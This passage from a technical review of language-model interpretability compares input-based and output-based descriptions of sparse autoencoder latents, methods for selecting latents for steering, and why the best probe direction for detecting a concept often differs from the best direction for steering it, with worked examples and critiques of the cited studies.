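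The researchers then tested each description in two ways. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the feature's peak activation was higher on average in the first five. For the output test, the researchers had the model write up to 25 tokens after each of three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", while they amplified the feature at four strengths. They did the same for two other features picked at random. GPT-4o mini then received the description and the three sets of 12 texts, and had to pick the set that matched the description; random guessing would be correct a third of the time.

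The table gives the percentages of descriptions that passed the input test and the output test, in that order. The 95% confidence intervals extend one to three percentage points on either side.

| Evidence for the description | Gemma-2 2B, residual-stream SAEs | Gemma-2 2B, MLP SAEs | Llama-3.1 8B, residual-stream SAEs | Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest activations | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
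| Vocabulary projection | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| Token change | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| All three descriptions joined | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

Activation-based descriptions of Gemma MLP SAE latents did no better than guessing on the output test, within the margin of error, and those of Llama neurons did only slightly better. In three of the four feature sets, the better of the two effect-based methods scored five to nine points higher than activation-based descriptions. The exception was the Llama residual-stream SAEs, where token change only tied with activation-based descriptions and vocabulary projection did worse, although Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the advantage as holding across all models and feature types. Combining all three descriptions gave the best output score for every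 feature set except the neurons, but no method got more than half of the MLP features right.

Improving a neuron's activation-based description doesn't seem to make it much better at describing the neuron's effects. For the Llama neurons, the researchers also tested descriptions from Transluce, a research lab whose pipeline writes several candidates for each neuron and keeps the one with the best simulation score. These scored 89.8% on the input test, against 85.6% for the simpler method, but only 39.0% on the output test, against 36.9%.

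The input percentages are hard to compare between columns. A neuron has some activation on almost any text, so a random description would pass the input test about half the time. An SAE latent is usually zero on all ten sentences, which makes the description fail. The output test is also fairly easy to pass, because the wrong answers come from random features. The description "conflict" would probably be enough to pick out texts about war from texts about cookery and software, even though it doesn't predict the specific phrases. Gur-Arieh and colleagues add that the test is noisy, that it doesn't separate concepts a feature promotes from those it suppresses, and that token-based methods can't easily describe features with no natural wording, such as those that track position in a text.

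### How often the two descriptions agree

The researchers also compared descriptions by hand for 100 SAE latents in Gemma-2, half from MLP layers and half from the residual stream. For each latent they read the activation-based description next to the one from vocabulary projection:

- In 41% of cases the two were similar. One latent had both an activation-based and a projected description about storytelling genres such as horror and drama.
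- In 23% they described different aspects of one role, as in the trade-war example. Another latent was active on political events and milestones, and promoted words for days, weeks and months.
- In 23% the projected tokens expressed a broader version of the concept. The researchers put a latent for bird species here, because its tokens concerned birdwatching in general.
- In 13% they found no clear relation.

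These figures probably understate the disagreement in an ordinary SAE, because the sample included only descriptions that had passed both the input and the output test. The 13% also point to a limit of the tests. If two unrelated descriptions of one latent can both pass, passing doesn't establish that a description is complete, or even that it names the most important thing the latent does.

Some features that seem never to activate show a closer connection between what they respond to and what they produce. Researchers call a latent dead if no text in a large dataset activates it, so activation-based methods cannot describe it. The decoder direction still exists, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues described 1,850 dead latents of Gemma-2 from their effects and used those descriptions to search for inputs. For each latent, they tried 150 sentences written to fit the description and 1,450 short combinations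 of the promoted and suppressed tokens. Of the residual-stream latents, 62% were activated by at least one of these inputs, compared with only 9.1% of the MLP latents. Most of the successes came from a prompt containing just the start-of-text marker and one token, which is unlike normal text, and 1,600 attempts per latent is a large number. Still, the result suggests that many residual-stream latents respond to tokens related to the ones they write.

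### Features that are easier to describe by what they do

For some features, the only simple description may be one based on their effects. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words about reputation. It is active wherever such a word is a likely continuation. Those contexts have no simple property in common, and the latent's activation-based description scored only 0.6 on their detection test. Describing the latent by its inputs would mean summarising all the computation that makes a word about reputation likely. Paulo and colleagues call this kind of feature an output feature, meaning one that causes an easily explained property of the output.

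They introduced intervention scoring to grade descriptions of such effects. A language model reads text that the subject model wrote with the feature amplified, and the score is how much more probable the description $z$ becomes compared with reading ordinary text:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{i \sim G_I(x)} \log p(z \mid i) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{g \sim G(x)} \log p(z \mid g)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $i$ is a continuation written under the intervention, and $g$ is one written without it. If the logarithms are natural, a score of 1 means that the steered text makes the description about 2.7 times as likely. A strong enough intervention can make a model repeat one phrase forever, and such text is very easy to describe, so Paulo and colleagues compare scores only at a fixed strength. They define strength as the average KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions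 differ) between the model's next-token predictions with and without the intervention.

Latents from a trained SAE scored higher than latents from a randomly initialised one, and correct descriptions scored higher than shuffled ones. Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. Fuzzing graded an activation-based description of each latent, while intervention scoring graded an effect-based one. The correlation therefore means that latents which are hard to describe by their inputs tend to be slightly easier to describe by their effects. Later papers cite it as evidence that high activation-based scores are, if anything, a sign of worse predictions of causal effects, but it doesn't show how well a good activation-based description predicts the effects of the same latent.

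### Choosing features by their output score

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, quantified the distinction with two scores that can be computed without a written description. Both use the 20 tokens with the highest vocabulary projection for a latent $\ell$.

The input score measures how often the latent is active on those same tokens. Arad and colleagues took between 20 and 100 sentences that strongly activate the latent, and collected the token with the highest activation in each. With $T$ for the collected tokens,

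$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

The output score measures whether amplifying the latent makes the model produce those tokens. The researchers used one neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and added ten times the largest latent activation at that point to the latent's own. They then found the token $\ell^*$ from the list that ranked highest in the model's predictions, and combined its rank $r$ and probability $p$, where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary:

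$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r(\ell^*)}{|V|}\right) p(\ell^*), \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

When $\ell^*$ ranks near the top, the bracket is close to 1, so the output score is roughly the probability the intervention adds. One forward pass per latent is usually enough because the unsteered value on a neutral prompt is close to zero.

A latent in layer 8 of Gemma-2 2B has a high input score, 0.82, and an output score of about 0.000005. Its top projected tokens are all versions of "primary", and "primary" with a leading space is among the tokens that strongly activate it. Weak steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model write "school" over and over. The latent acts as though the previous word had been "primary", so the model predicts a word that usually follows it. A latent in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score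 of 0.81. Its top projected tokens are versions of "hair", and steering with it at a moderate strength made the model describe a girl in a crowd, "her hair a mess, but her hair was hers".

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents from every layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the network, input scores were high and output scores were near zero, and in the last third the pattern reversed. Latents in between mostly scored low on both, so they may do intermediate work that neither score measures. Very few latents scored high on both, and those were awkward to steer with. One whose top token was "contact" made the model repeat "lenses", much as the "_primary" latent produced "school". Both effects are quite predictable given that the latent represents the word just read, but this also makes the first latent unsuitable for steering towards "contact".

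Removing latents with output scores below 0.01 discarded about 60% of them and improved steering. The average number of times a token from the latent's list appeared in a generated text rose by about 0.4, from between 0.5 and 0.6. Requiring a score of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4, while random subsets of the same size gave no significant improvement. These results are partly circular, because the output score and the measure of success use the same 20 tokens. A latent that strongly promotes its listed tokens on one prompt will tend to promote them on 50 others.

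AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, is a more independent test. It asks a model to follow an instruction while the researchers steer it towards a concept, and a language model rates the result from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept ($C$), following the instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$). The score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F},$$

which is zero if any rating is zero, so a fluent answer that ignores the concept gets nothing. The concepts come from lists of SAE labels, which makes the benchmark an interventional test of those labels too. SAEs did badly in the original results. On layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 9B they scored 0.191, compared with 0.630 for ReFT-r1, a weakly supervised way of learning a steering direction, and 1.075 for simply putting the request in the prompt.

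Arad and colleagues reran the SAE part on about 1,000 pairs of concepts and latents:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but that compares the filtered latents with AxBench's original figures. Their own unfiltered rerun already scored higher than those figures, possibly because they sampled different instructions or because the rating model is unstable. Compared with that rerun, filtering multiplied the score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The filter also removes concepts that have no suitable latent, while the figures for ReFT-r1 and prompting cover the full set, so the comparison with those methods somewhat favors SAEs.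 Still, the improvement over the rerun supports the main claim, that many latents with plausible labels are poor at producing the concepts their labels name.

### Interpretability and steering across 90 SAEs

If latents with clearer descriptions also steer better, an SAE with more interpretable latents should be better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* by training 90 SAEs across three language models, five architectures and six sparsity levels. They scored each SAE's interpretability as the average detection accuracy for descriptions of 1,000 latents, and scored its steering with AxBench's procedure on 100 of those latents.

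They compared the two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$. Take every pair of SAEs, and call the pair concordant if the more interpretable SAE also steers better, or discordant if it steers worse. Without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant pairs} - \text{discordant pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Across the 4,005 possible pairs of the 90 SAEs, $\tau$ was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). This means the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

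Some of this association may come from sparsity. $\tau$ was 0.54 among the SAEs with about 50 active latents per token, 0.18 at 160, and slightly but not significantly negative at 520 and above. Averaged over the groups with matched sparsity, it was 0.17, with an interval that includes zero. Each group has only 15 SAEs, so the individual figures are uncertain. The association also varied by architecture. For one of the five, $\tau$ was −0.20, which is also not significantly different from zero.

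Wang and colleagues then looked for the latents that do most to change the output. They measured the shape of the model's next-token distribution by averaging over its $k$ most probable tokens, and recorded the change when they amplified a single latent $f$:

$$C_k(p) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j, \qquad \Delta C_k(f) = C_k(p_{\text{steered}}) - C_k(p_{\text{unsteered}})$$

They call this the change in token confidence, and read a lower $C_k$ as higher confidence. That reading is unreliable: with $k = 2$, an even split between two tokens gives $C_k = 0.69$, while probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31. This doesn't affect the selection, which uses only the size of the change. The measure also doesn't refer to any concept, so it picks out latents that affect the next token in any way.

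Even so, selecting latents this way worked better than selecting them by output score:

| Selection of latents | Gemma-2 2B | Qwen-2.5 3B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.5% over the output score. The figures in the table imply improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%, so they presumably averaged over individual SAEs. Their procedure also tries several tiers of latents for each SAE and keeps whichever steers best, which could account for some of the improvement.

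After this selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering gain, the percentage by which selection improved an SAE's score, was −0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. The earlier 0.30 was the correlation between interpretability and the steering score itself. The same absolute improvement is a smaller percentage for an SAE that steers well before selection. Since more interpretable SAEs tended to start with higher scores, this alone would push the correlation with gain down. The near-zero correlation means that interpretability does not predict how much an SAE will benefit from selecting its latents, but it does not show whether interpretability still predicts the steering score after selection.

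Neither correlation says much about single latents, because each SAE contributes only an average. Imagine two SAEs with two latents each:

| | Interpretability | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| SAE P, latent 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| SAE P, latent 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| SAE Q, latent 1 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| SAE Q, latent 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

SAE P has the higher average on both measures, so $\tau$ across the two SAEs is 1, but within each SAE the more interpretable latent steers worse. There can also be no correlation across SAEs and a strong one within each. The correlation of 0.30 is therefore useful for choosing between two SAEs when someone can't run steering experiments, but finding out whether a particular latent has the effect its label describes requires amplifying that latent.

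### What steering costs and how researchers select features

A latent can produce its concept and still be a poor way to control a model if intervening on it makes the rest of the text worse. Usha Bhalla and colleagues (2024) measured whether interventions produced the intended concept and whether the text stayed coherent. They compared SAEs and linear probes with methods that take directions from the model's map to its vocabulary, in four models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3 8B. The vocabulary-based methods did best on simple, concrete concepts. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that probes pick up spurious correlations and that SAE labels are often wrong. All the methods were inconsistent across concepts and models, and interventions often damaged coherence enough that ordinary prompting worked better.

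Despite these results, selecting features by their activations is still common. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) lists eight recent works that choose or weight SAE features by comparing activations on contrasting sets of examples, such as toxic and harmless text, and its own method also builds on such statistics. This comparison is more informative than a label based on a latent's strongest activations because it is specific to the task, but it still measures only when latents are active.

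Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested four ways of ranking latents by such contrasts. Steering success rose at first as they used more of the top-ranked latents, then levelled off or fell, so some highly ranked latents were useless or harmful. They also took the top 100 latents, kept the first 50, and replaced the rest with 50 drawn at random from ranks 51 to 150. Some of the 32 draws steered better than the original 100. This is weak evidence against the ranking on its own, since a few of 32 random draws would probably beat the original even if the ranking were quite good.

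Their explanation is that SAEs often split one concept into several latents with similar directions. Some of these latents activate very differently on the contrasting examples and others hardly differ, but adding any of them has a similar effect on the output. Their method therefore starts from the highest-ranked latents and adds others with similar directions, giving less weight to less similar ones. With one ranking method on Llama-2 7B, the success rate on removing toxicity rose from 80.8% to 85.3%. Most of the other gains were between 0 and 3 percentage points. These gains fit the idea that activation rankings miss some useful latents, but they don't suggest that the rankings are worthless.

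A more direct approach is to use activations to find candidates and a quick intervention to check them. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) keeps the 300 latents that are more often active on task prompts than on neutral ones, then clamps each at a reference value and discards those that barely change the output distribution. In the two-unit network, this clamping test would remove unit B. The test doesn't show whether a latent that passes has the intended effect or a different one. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) aims to forecast unwanted effects from statistics alone.

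### Vision models

Features that respond to a concept sometimes also produce the corresponding behavior. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) studied SAE latents in the planner of a driving model. The researchers edited camera images to turn a green light red, or to add a stop sign or a pedestrian, and measured how much each latent's activation changed. They then amplified the same latents directly and measured how much harder the car braked. Among the latents that responded most to each edit, those with larger increases in activation also tended to cause more braking.

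This setting is favourable for several reasons. The planner is close to the car's actions, so less computation remains to transform a latent's effect. The edits are also better evidence than ordinary activations, because they change one object and leave most of the scene alone. A latent that tends to be active at busy junctions would respond less to a light changing colour. Finally, the comparison tested only whether the car braked more, which is a much coarser prediction than predicting what a language model will write.

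In vision models, intervening on a feature can also generate its description. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) worked with models that pass the output of an image encoder to a language model. They gave the encoder an empty image, amplified one SAE latent inside it, and prompted the language model to describe the image. Because the image was empty, the description had to come from the latent or from the language model's default tendencies. Larger language models gave better descriptions. Combining steering with the images that activate each latent most strongly gave the best results, which agrees with what Gur-Arieh and colleagues found for text.

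## Why the best direction for detecting a concept may not control it

An SAE latent has separate vectors for reading and writing, so a mismatch between them is easy to spot. Researchers working with labelled examples often have only one vector. They collect activations on texts with and without a concept, fit a probe, and reuse the probe's direction for steering. But adjusting the direction to detect the concept more accurately can make it less effective at producing the concept.

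### Cancelling correlated noise

Let $\mu_1$ be the average activation on texts with the concept and $\mu_0$ the average on texts without it. The simplest candidate for both jobs is the mean difference, $\Delta\mu = \mu_1 - \mu_0$. The best linear detector is usually a different vector, the Fisher discriminant:

$$w = \Sigma_W^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

Here $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance, which measures how the coordinates vary, individually and together, among texts with the same label. The discriminant maximises the variance of the score $w^\top h$ between the classes relative to its variance within them. If activations in both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC.

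Two coordinates are enough to see what the inverse covariance does. Suppose the class means differ by $\Delta\mu = (1, 0)$, and within each class both coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The second coordinate, $h_2$, has the same distribution whether or not the concept is present, so it is useless as a detector by itself. But it shares most of its noise with $h_1$, and subtracting it removes that noise:

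$$w \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

This direction is about 42 degrees from the mean difference. The score $h_1 - 0.9h_2$ still differs by 1 between the classes, but its variance within a class is only $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. For Gaussian classes whose means are $d'$ standard deviations apart, the AUROC is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution:

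| Score | Class difference | Standard deviation | $d'$ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ (mean difference) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| $h_1 - 0.9h_2$ (discriminant) | 1 | 0.44 | 2.29 | 0.95 |

The same two directions have different effects when used for steering. Adding $(1, 0)$ moves the average activation for text without the concept to the average for text with it. Adding $(1, -0.9)$ raises $h_1$ by the same amount but also lowers $h_2$ by 0.9, although the classes don't differ in $h_2$. If a later layer uses $h_2$ for something else, lowering it has a side effect. The resulting activation is also unusual, because $h_1$ and $h_2$ mostly rise and fall together on ordinary text.

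Whether the mean difference steers better than the discriminant depends on what the later layers compute. If the concept's logit is $h_1$, a push of length 1 raises it by 1 along the mean difference and by 0.74 along the discriminant. If the later layers also cancel the noise, so that the logit is $h_1 - 0.9h_2$, the same push raises it by 1 along the mean difference and by 1.35 along the discriminant. The activations and labels are identical in the two cases, so nobody could tell from them which direction will steer better.

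### A detector's weights and the pattern it detects

Neuroscientists ran into the same problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings and read the weights as a map of where the signal was. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two measurement channels. The first records a brain signal plus a heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best classifier has weights $(1, -1)$. Someone who read large weights as brain activity would conclude that the signal is equally strong in both channels, even though the second contains none of it. In another example, the best classifier gives a channel with no information about the class twice the weight of the informative one.

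Haufe and colleagues separate the filter, the weights that extract a signal from the data, from the pattern, which shows how strongly the signal appears in each channel. For a single filter $w$, the pattern is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_h w}{\text{Var}(w^\top h)}$$

where $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance of the data over both classes together. In the two-coordinate example, with equally many texts in each class, the difference in means adds 0.25 to the variance of $h_1$, so

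$$\Sigma_h w = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.9 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.44 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The pattern points along $(1, 0)$, the direction of the mean difference. The same is true of any Fisher discriminant, whose filter is $\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$ and whose pattern is proportional to $\Delta\mu$. The filter and the pattern are parallel only if $w$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma_h$, as it would be if all the coordinates were uncorrelated and equally variable. Brain recordings hardly ever meet that condition, and there is no reason to expect a language model's activations to meet it.

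The pattern is a more sensible first guess for steering than the filter because it describes how activations change when the concept is present. But it still summarizes only unaltered runs, so it may not predict the effect of an intervention. In the two-unit network, A and B have identical patterns, although B has no effect on the output.

### The causal inner product

At the very end of a language model, the relation between reading and writing can be worked out without any texts. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, start from the fact that the logit of a token $y$ is $\lambda(x)^\top\gamma(y)$, where $\lambda(x)$ is the final activation on the context $x$ and $\gamma(y)$ is the token's row of the unembedding matrix. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" are therefore

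$$\lambda(x)^\top\big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big)$$

The difference between the two rows is a ready-made probe for the concept that separates the words. Call this direction $\bar\gamma_W$ for a concept $W$. A good steering direction $\bar\lambda_W$ has to meet a second requirement. It should raise the log-odds for $W$ and leave alone every concept $Z$ that can vary independently of it, such as whether the output is in English or French. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) writes these conditions as

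$$\bar\lambda_W^\top\bar\gamma_W > 0, \qquad \bar\lambda_W^\top\bar\gamma_Z = 0$$

Suppose that $\bar\gamma_W = (1, 0)$ and $\bar\gamma_Z = (1, 1)$. Adding the probe direction for $W$, $(1, 0)$, to the activation raises the log-odds of both concepts by 1. Adding $(1, -1)$ raises the log-odds of $W$ by 1 and leaves those of $Z$ unchanged, so steering $W$ without affecting $Z$ requires a different direction from the probe's.

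Park and colleagues found a general rule for the tilt. They define a causal inner product, a way of measuring angles under which independent concepts are orthogonal, and estimate it from $\Sigma_\gamma$, the covariance of the unembedding rows over the vocabulary:

$$\langle\bar\gamma_W, \bar\gamma_Z\rangle_C = \bar\gamma_W^\top\Sigma_\gamma^{-1}\bar\gamma_Z, \qquad \bar\lambda_W = \Sigma_\gamma^{-1}\bar\gamma_W$$

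The second equation turns a probe into a steering direction. If the vocabulary in the small example varies equally and independently along its two concepts, $\Sigma_\gamma$ is proportional to $\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$, and the equation gives the correct steering direction, $(1, -1)$.

Haufe and colleagues multiply the detector by $\Sigma_h$, the covariance of activations across texts, whereas this rule multiplies it by the inverse of $\Sigma_\gamma$, the covariance of output vectors across tokens. The two are compatible because the covariances describe different things. They would agree on every concept if $\Sigma_h$ were proportional to $\Sigma_\gamma^{-1}$, which is a strong condition. The inverse-covariance rule also assumes that logits are a linear function of the activation. Most researchers steer in the middle of the network, where the change still passes through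 many nonlinear layers, so the best direction there has to be found by experiment.

### Comparing directions at equal side effects

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between the discriminant and the mean difference. They used two concepts, the truth of answers to questions and the sentiment of reviews, in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. With thousands of coordinates and fewer examples, the estimated $\Sigma_W$ has no inverse, so they added a multiple of the identity matrix:

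$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

This $\lambda$ is a number, unrelated to the activation $\lambda(x)$, and is expressed in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per coordinate. When $\lambda$ is large, the identity term dominates and $w_\lambda$ approaches the mean difference. When it is small, the correction for correlated noise is strong.

They measured detection by AUROC on held-out texts. For steering, they added each direction to the activations and measured how far the output moved. For truthfulness, they used the gap in log-likelihood between the true answer and the most likely false one. For sentiment, they used the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones after "Overall, the experience was". Stronger steering changes the output more on any text, so they compared directions at strengths that produced the same side effect,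 defined as the average KL divergence between next-token predictions with and without steering on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences.

In all six combinations of model and concept, detection was best near $\lambda = \tau$, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. Steering was best further towards the mean difference, between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$. A coarser sweep over ten layers per model gave the same order in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer. The exception was an early layer of LLaMA, where the mean difference didn't steer truthfulness at all. The count of 59 is slightly lenient because it includes four combinations where the range of near-best detectors overlapped with the range of near-best steering directions.

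The size of the gap varies more than its sign. On truthfulness, the best probe moved the answers 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did. In LLaMA, the mean difference raised the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to its rival by 0.33, a factor of about 1.4 in likelihood, while the probe raised it by 0.07. On sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and directions between the two steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference.

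Much of that contrast between the two concepts came from the choice of texts. For sentiment, the probe had read up to 120 words of a review, but the steering prompts had only 24 words and an added phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for both jobs, the advantage of the in-between directions vanished in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The table shows how strongly the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ steered, as a fraction of the effect of the mean difference:

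| Concept | Model | Original texts | Matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 |

In the Gemma truthfulness row, a direction from the probe end steered better than the mean difference, mainly because removing an instruction from the prompt cut the mean difference's effect by two thirds. The best steering direction was still further along the range than the best probe. For LLaMA sentiment with matched texts, the best probe had moved to $32\tau$, so 0.22 understates how well the best detector would have steered. The safest reading is that detection and steering work best in different parts of the range, and that the mean difference is a reasonable default for steering, with exceptions.

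The geometry explains most of the pattern. If only the part of a push along the mean difference affects the output, a direction's effect should equal its cosine with the mean difference multiplied by how much larger a push the side-effect budget allows. On truthfulness and sentiment, directions at the probe end had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46, and the budget allowed pushes 1.3 to 1.5 times as large. Along the range, the predicted effects correlated with the measured ones at 0.91 to 1.00. Individual predictions were sometimes well off, especially in Gemma, where the probe's predicted effect on truthfulness was 0.33 and its measured effect was 0.64.

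Gemma's mean-difference direction was also the opposite of unit B. It barely detected either concept, with an AUROC of 0.60 on truthfulness and 0.63 on sentiment, yet steering with it worked. A researcher who screened directions by how well they detect the concept would have discarded it.

A direction used for steering and one used as a probe need different rules to move between models. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the activation spaces of each pair of models, using neutral text. A steering direction is a change in the activation, so the map from the first model to the second can be applied to it directly. A probe is a rule for scoring activations, so it must be converted with the transpose of the map from the second model to the first. Gemma's mean differences, moved with the steering rule, had 62% to 81% of the effect of the other models' own directions. Moved with the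 probe rule, they had almost no effect. Probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance AUROC after the move, while mean differences kept 44% to 93% of their steering effect. This may not mean that probes survive the move better, because the two percentages measure different things and losses are hard to see in AUROC when it is close to 1.

These results cover one way of computing a probe, and the main analysis uses one layer per model. Sadeghi and Becker also measured likelihoods rather than whether the model changed its answer. The split was weaker for a third concept, whether the model could reach a correct answer to a factual question. The probe made Qwen and Gemma say "I don't know" about as often as the mean difference did.

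### Detecting invented places

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider gap between detection and control. Gemma 2 2B made up answers to about 70% of questions about invented things, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" Yet from layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated 50 such questions from 50 about real things with an AUROC of 1.000. The information needed to decline was therefore available, and the researchers tested whether its direction could make the model decline.

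They built a detection direction in two ways. The first was the difference between the average activations on questions about invented entities and about real ones. The second used hand-picked tokens, subtracting the average unembedding row of confident openings such as "The" and "Paris" from that of cautious ones such as "Unfortunately". They built a refusal direction in the second way only, with "No" and "cannot" among the promoted tokens. Both detection directions detected invented entities almost perfectly, but they were nearly orthogonal to the refusal direction, with a cosine of −0.06 for the one built from activations and 0.12 for the one built from tokens. They were also nearly orthogonal to each other, with a cosine of 0.11. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, many different directions can separate the same 100 questions.

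Steering with the activation-based detector made the model refuse less often. This detector is a mean difference, so it can't have failed because it was tilted to cancel noise. A mean difference picks up everything that differs between two sets of prompts, and Galeone and colleagues suspect that this one mostly reflected how the questions were built. The hand-picked detector did better than the paper's title suggests, cutting made-up answers from about 70% to 40% without causing any refusals on 50 real questions. Its success is less surprising given that it consists of words that begin a cautious answer.

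The study also includes a case in which one direction both detects and controls a behavior. When asked for data in JSON, Gemma always wrapped it in code-block markers. The unembedding row for an opening brace minus the row for the marker gives a direction that separates wrapped from unwrapped outputs. Adding this direction to layers 20 to 25 removed the wrapping on every query, while none of 100 random directions did.

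Galeone and colleagues tested whether the cosine between a detector and a steering direction predicts if steering will work, and concluded that it doesn't. When measured independently, with a detector built from activations, the cosine was close to zero both for the format, which they could control completely, and for a behaviour they couldn't. The cosines were also similar in other models that behaved quite differently. Llama 3.2 1B, with a cosine of 0.20, refused every question about an invented entity without any steering. Gemma 2 9B, with a cosine of 0.13, resisted the intervention that worked on the smaller Gemma.

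They propose asking instead whether the direction that steers a behaviour also detects it. The format direction had an AUROC near 1, but the refusal direction had only about 0.7. Two behaviours are too few to establish a rule, and Gemma-3's mean difference counts against one because it steered truthfulness despite an AUROC of 0.60.

The figure of 0.12 itself deserves some suspicion, because the hand-picked lists overlap:

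| Direction | Tokens added | Tokens subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | I, Unfortunately, There, It, This | The, In, Paris, Tokyo, 1 |
| Refusal | No, cannot, doesn't, I | The, Yes, is, It |

"I" and "The" have the same sign in both directions, and "It" has opposite signs. If the rows for different tokens were orthogonal and equally long, the overlap alone would produce a cosine of

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{20} + \tfrac{1}{20} - \tfrac{1}{20}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{10}{25}}\,\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{16}}} \approx 0.11$$

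Real rows aren't orthogonal, so this is only a rough calculation. But Galeone and colleagues used the same lists for all four models, which could explain much of why the cosines fell in a narrow range, 0.12 to 0.20. They treated that narrow range as a regularity in how language models work.

The test sets were small too. The researchers rotated the hand-picked detector 15 degrees towards the refusal direction and tried it on new questions. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% on 30 obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% on 30 subtler inventions. The model wrongly refused one of 55 real questions. The researchers report no results for the unrotated detector on these questions, so it is unclear how much the rotation contributed. On an earlier set of 20 invented entities, refusals were 85% with the unrotated detector and 90% with the rotated one, a difference of one question.

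### Empathy and output language

Broadly similar methods give very different results for other concepts. Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, looked for a direction for each of two kinds of empathy in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B: affective empathy (a warm emotional reaction) and cognitive empathy (a stated understanding of what the other person is going through). Each direction was the difference between average activations on 100 examples rated high and 100 rated low. All six directions separated held-out examples, with class means between 1.3 and 2.3 standard deviations apart.

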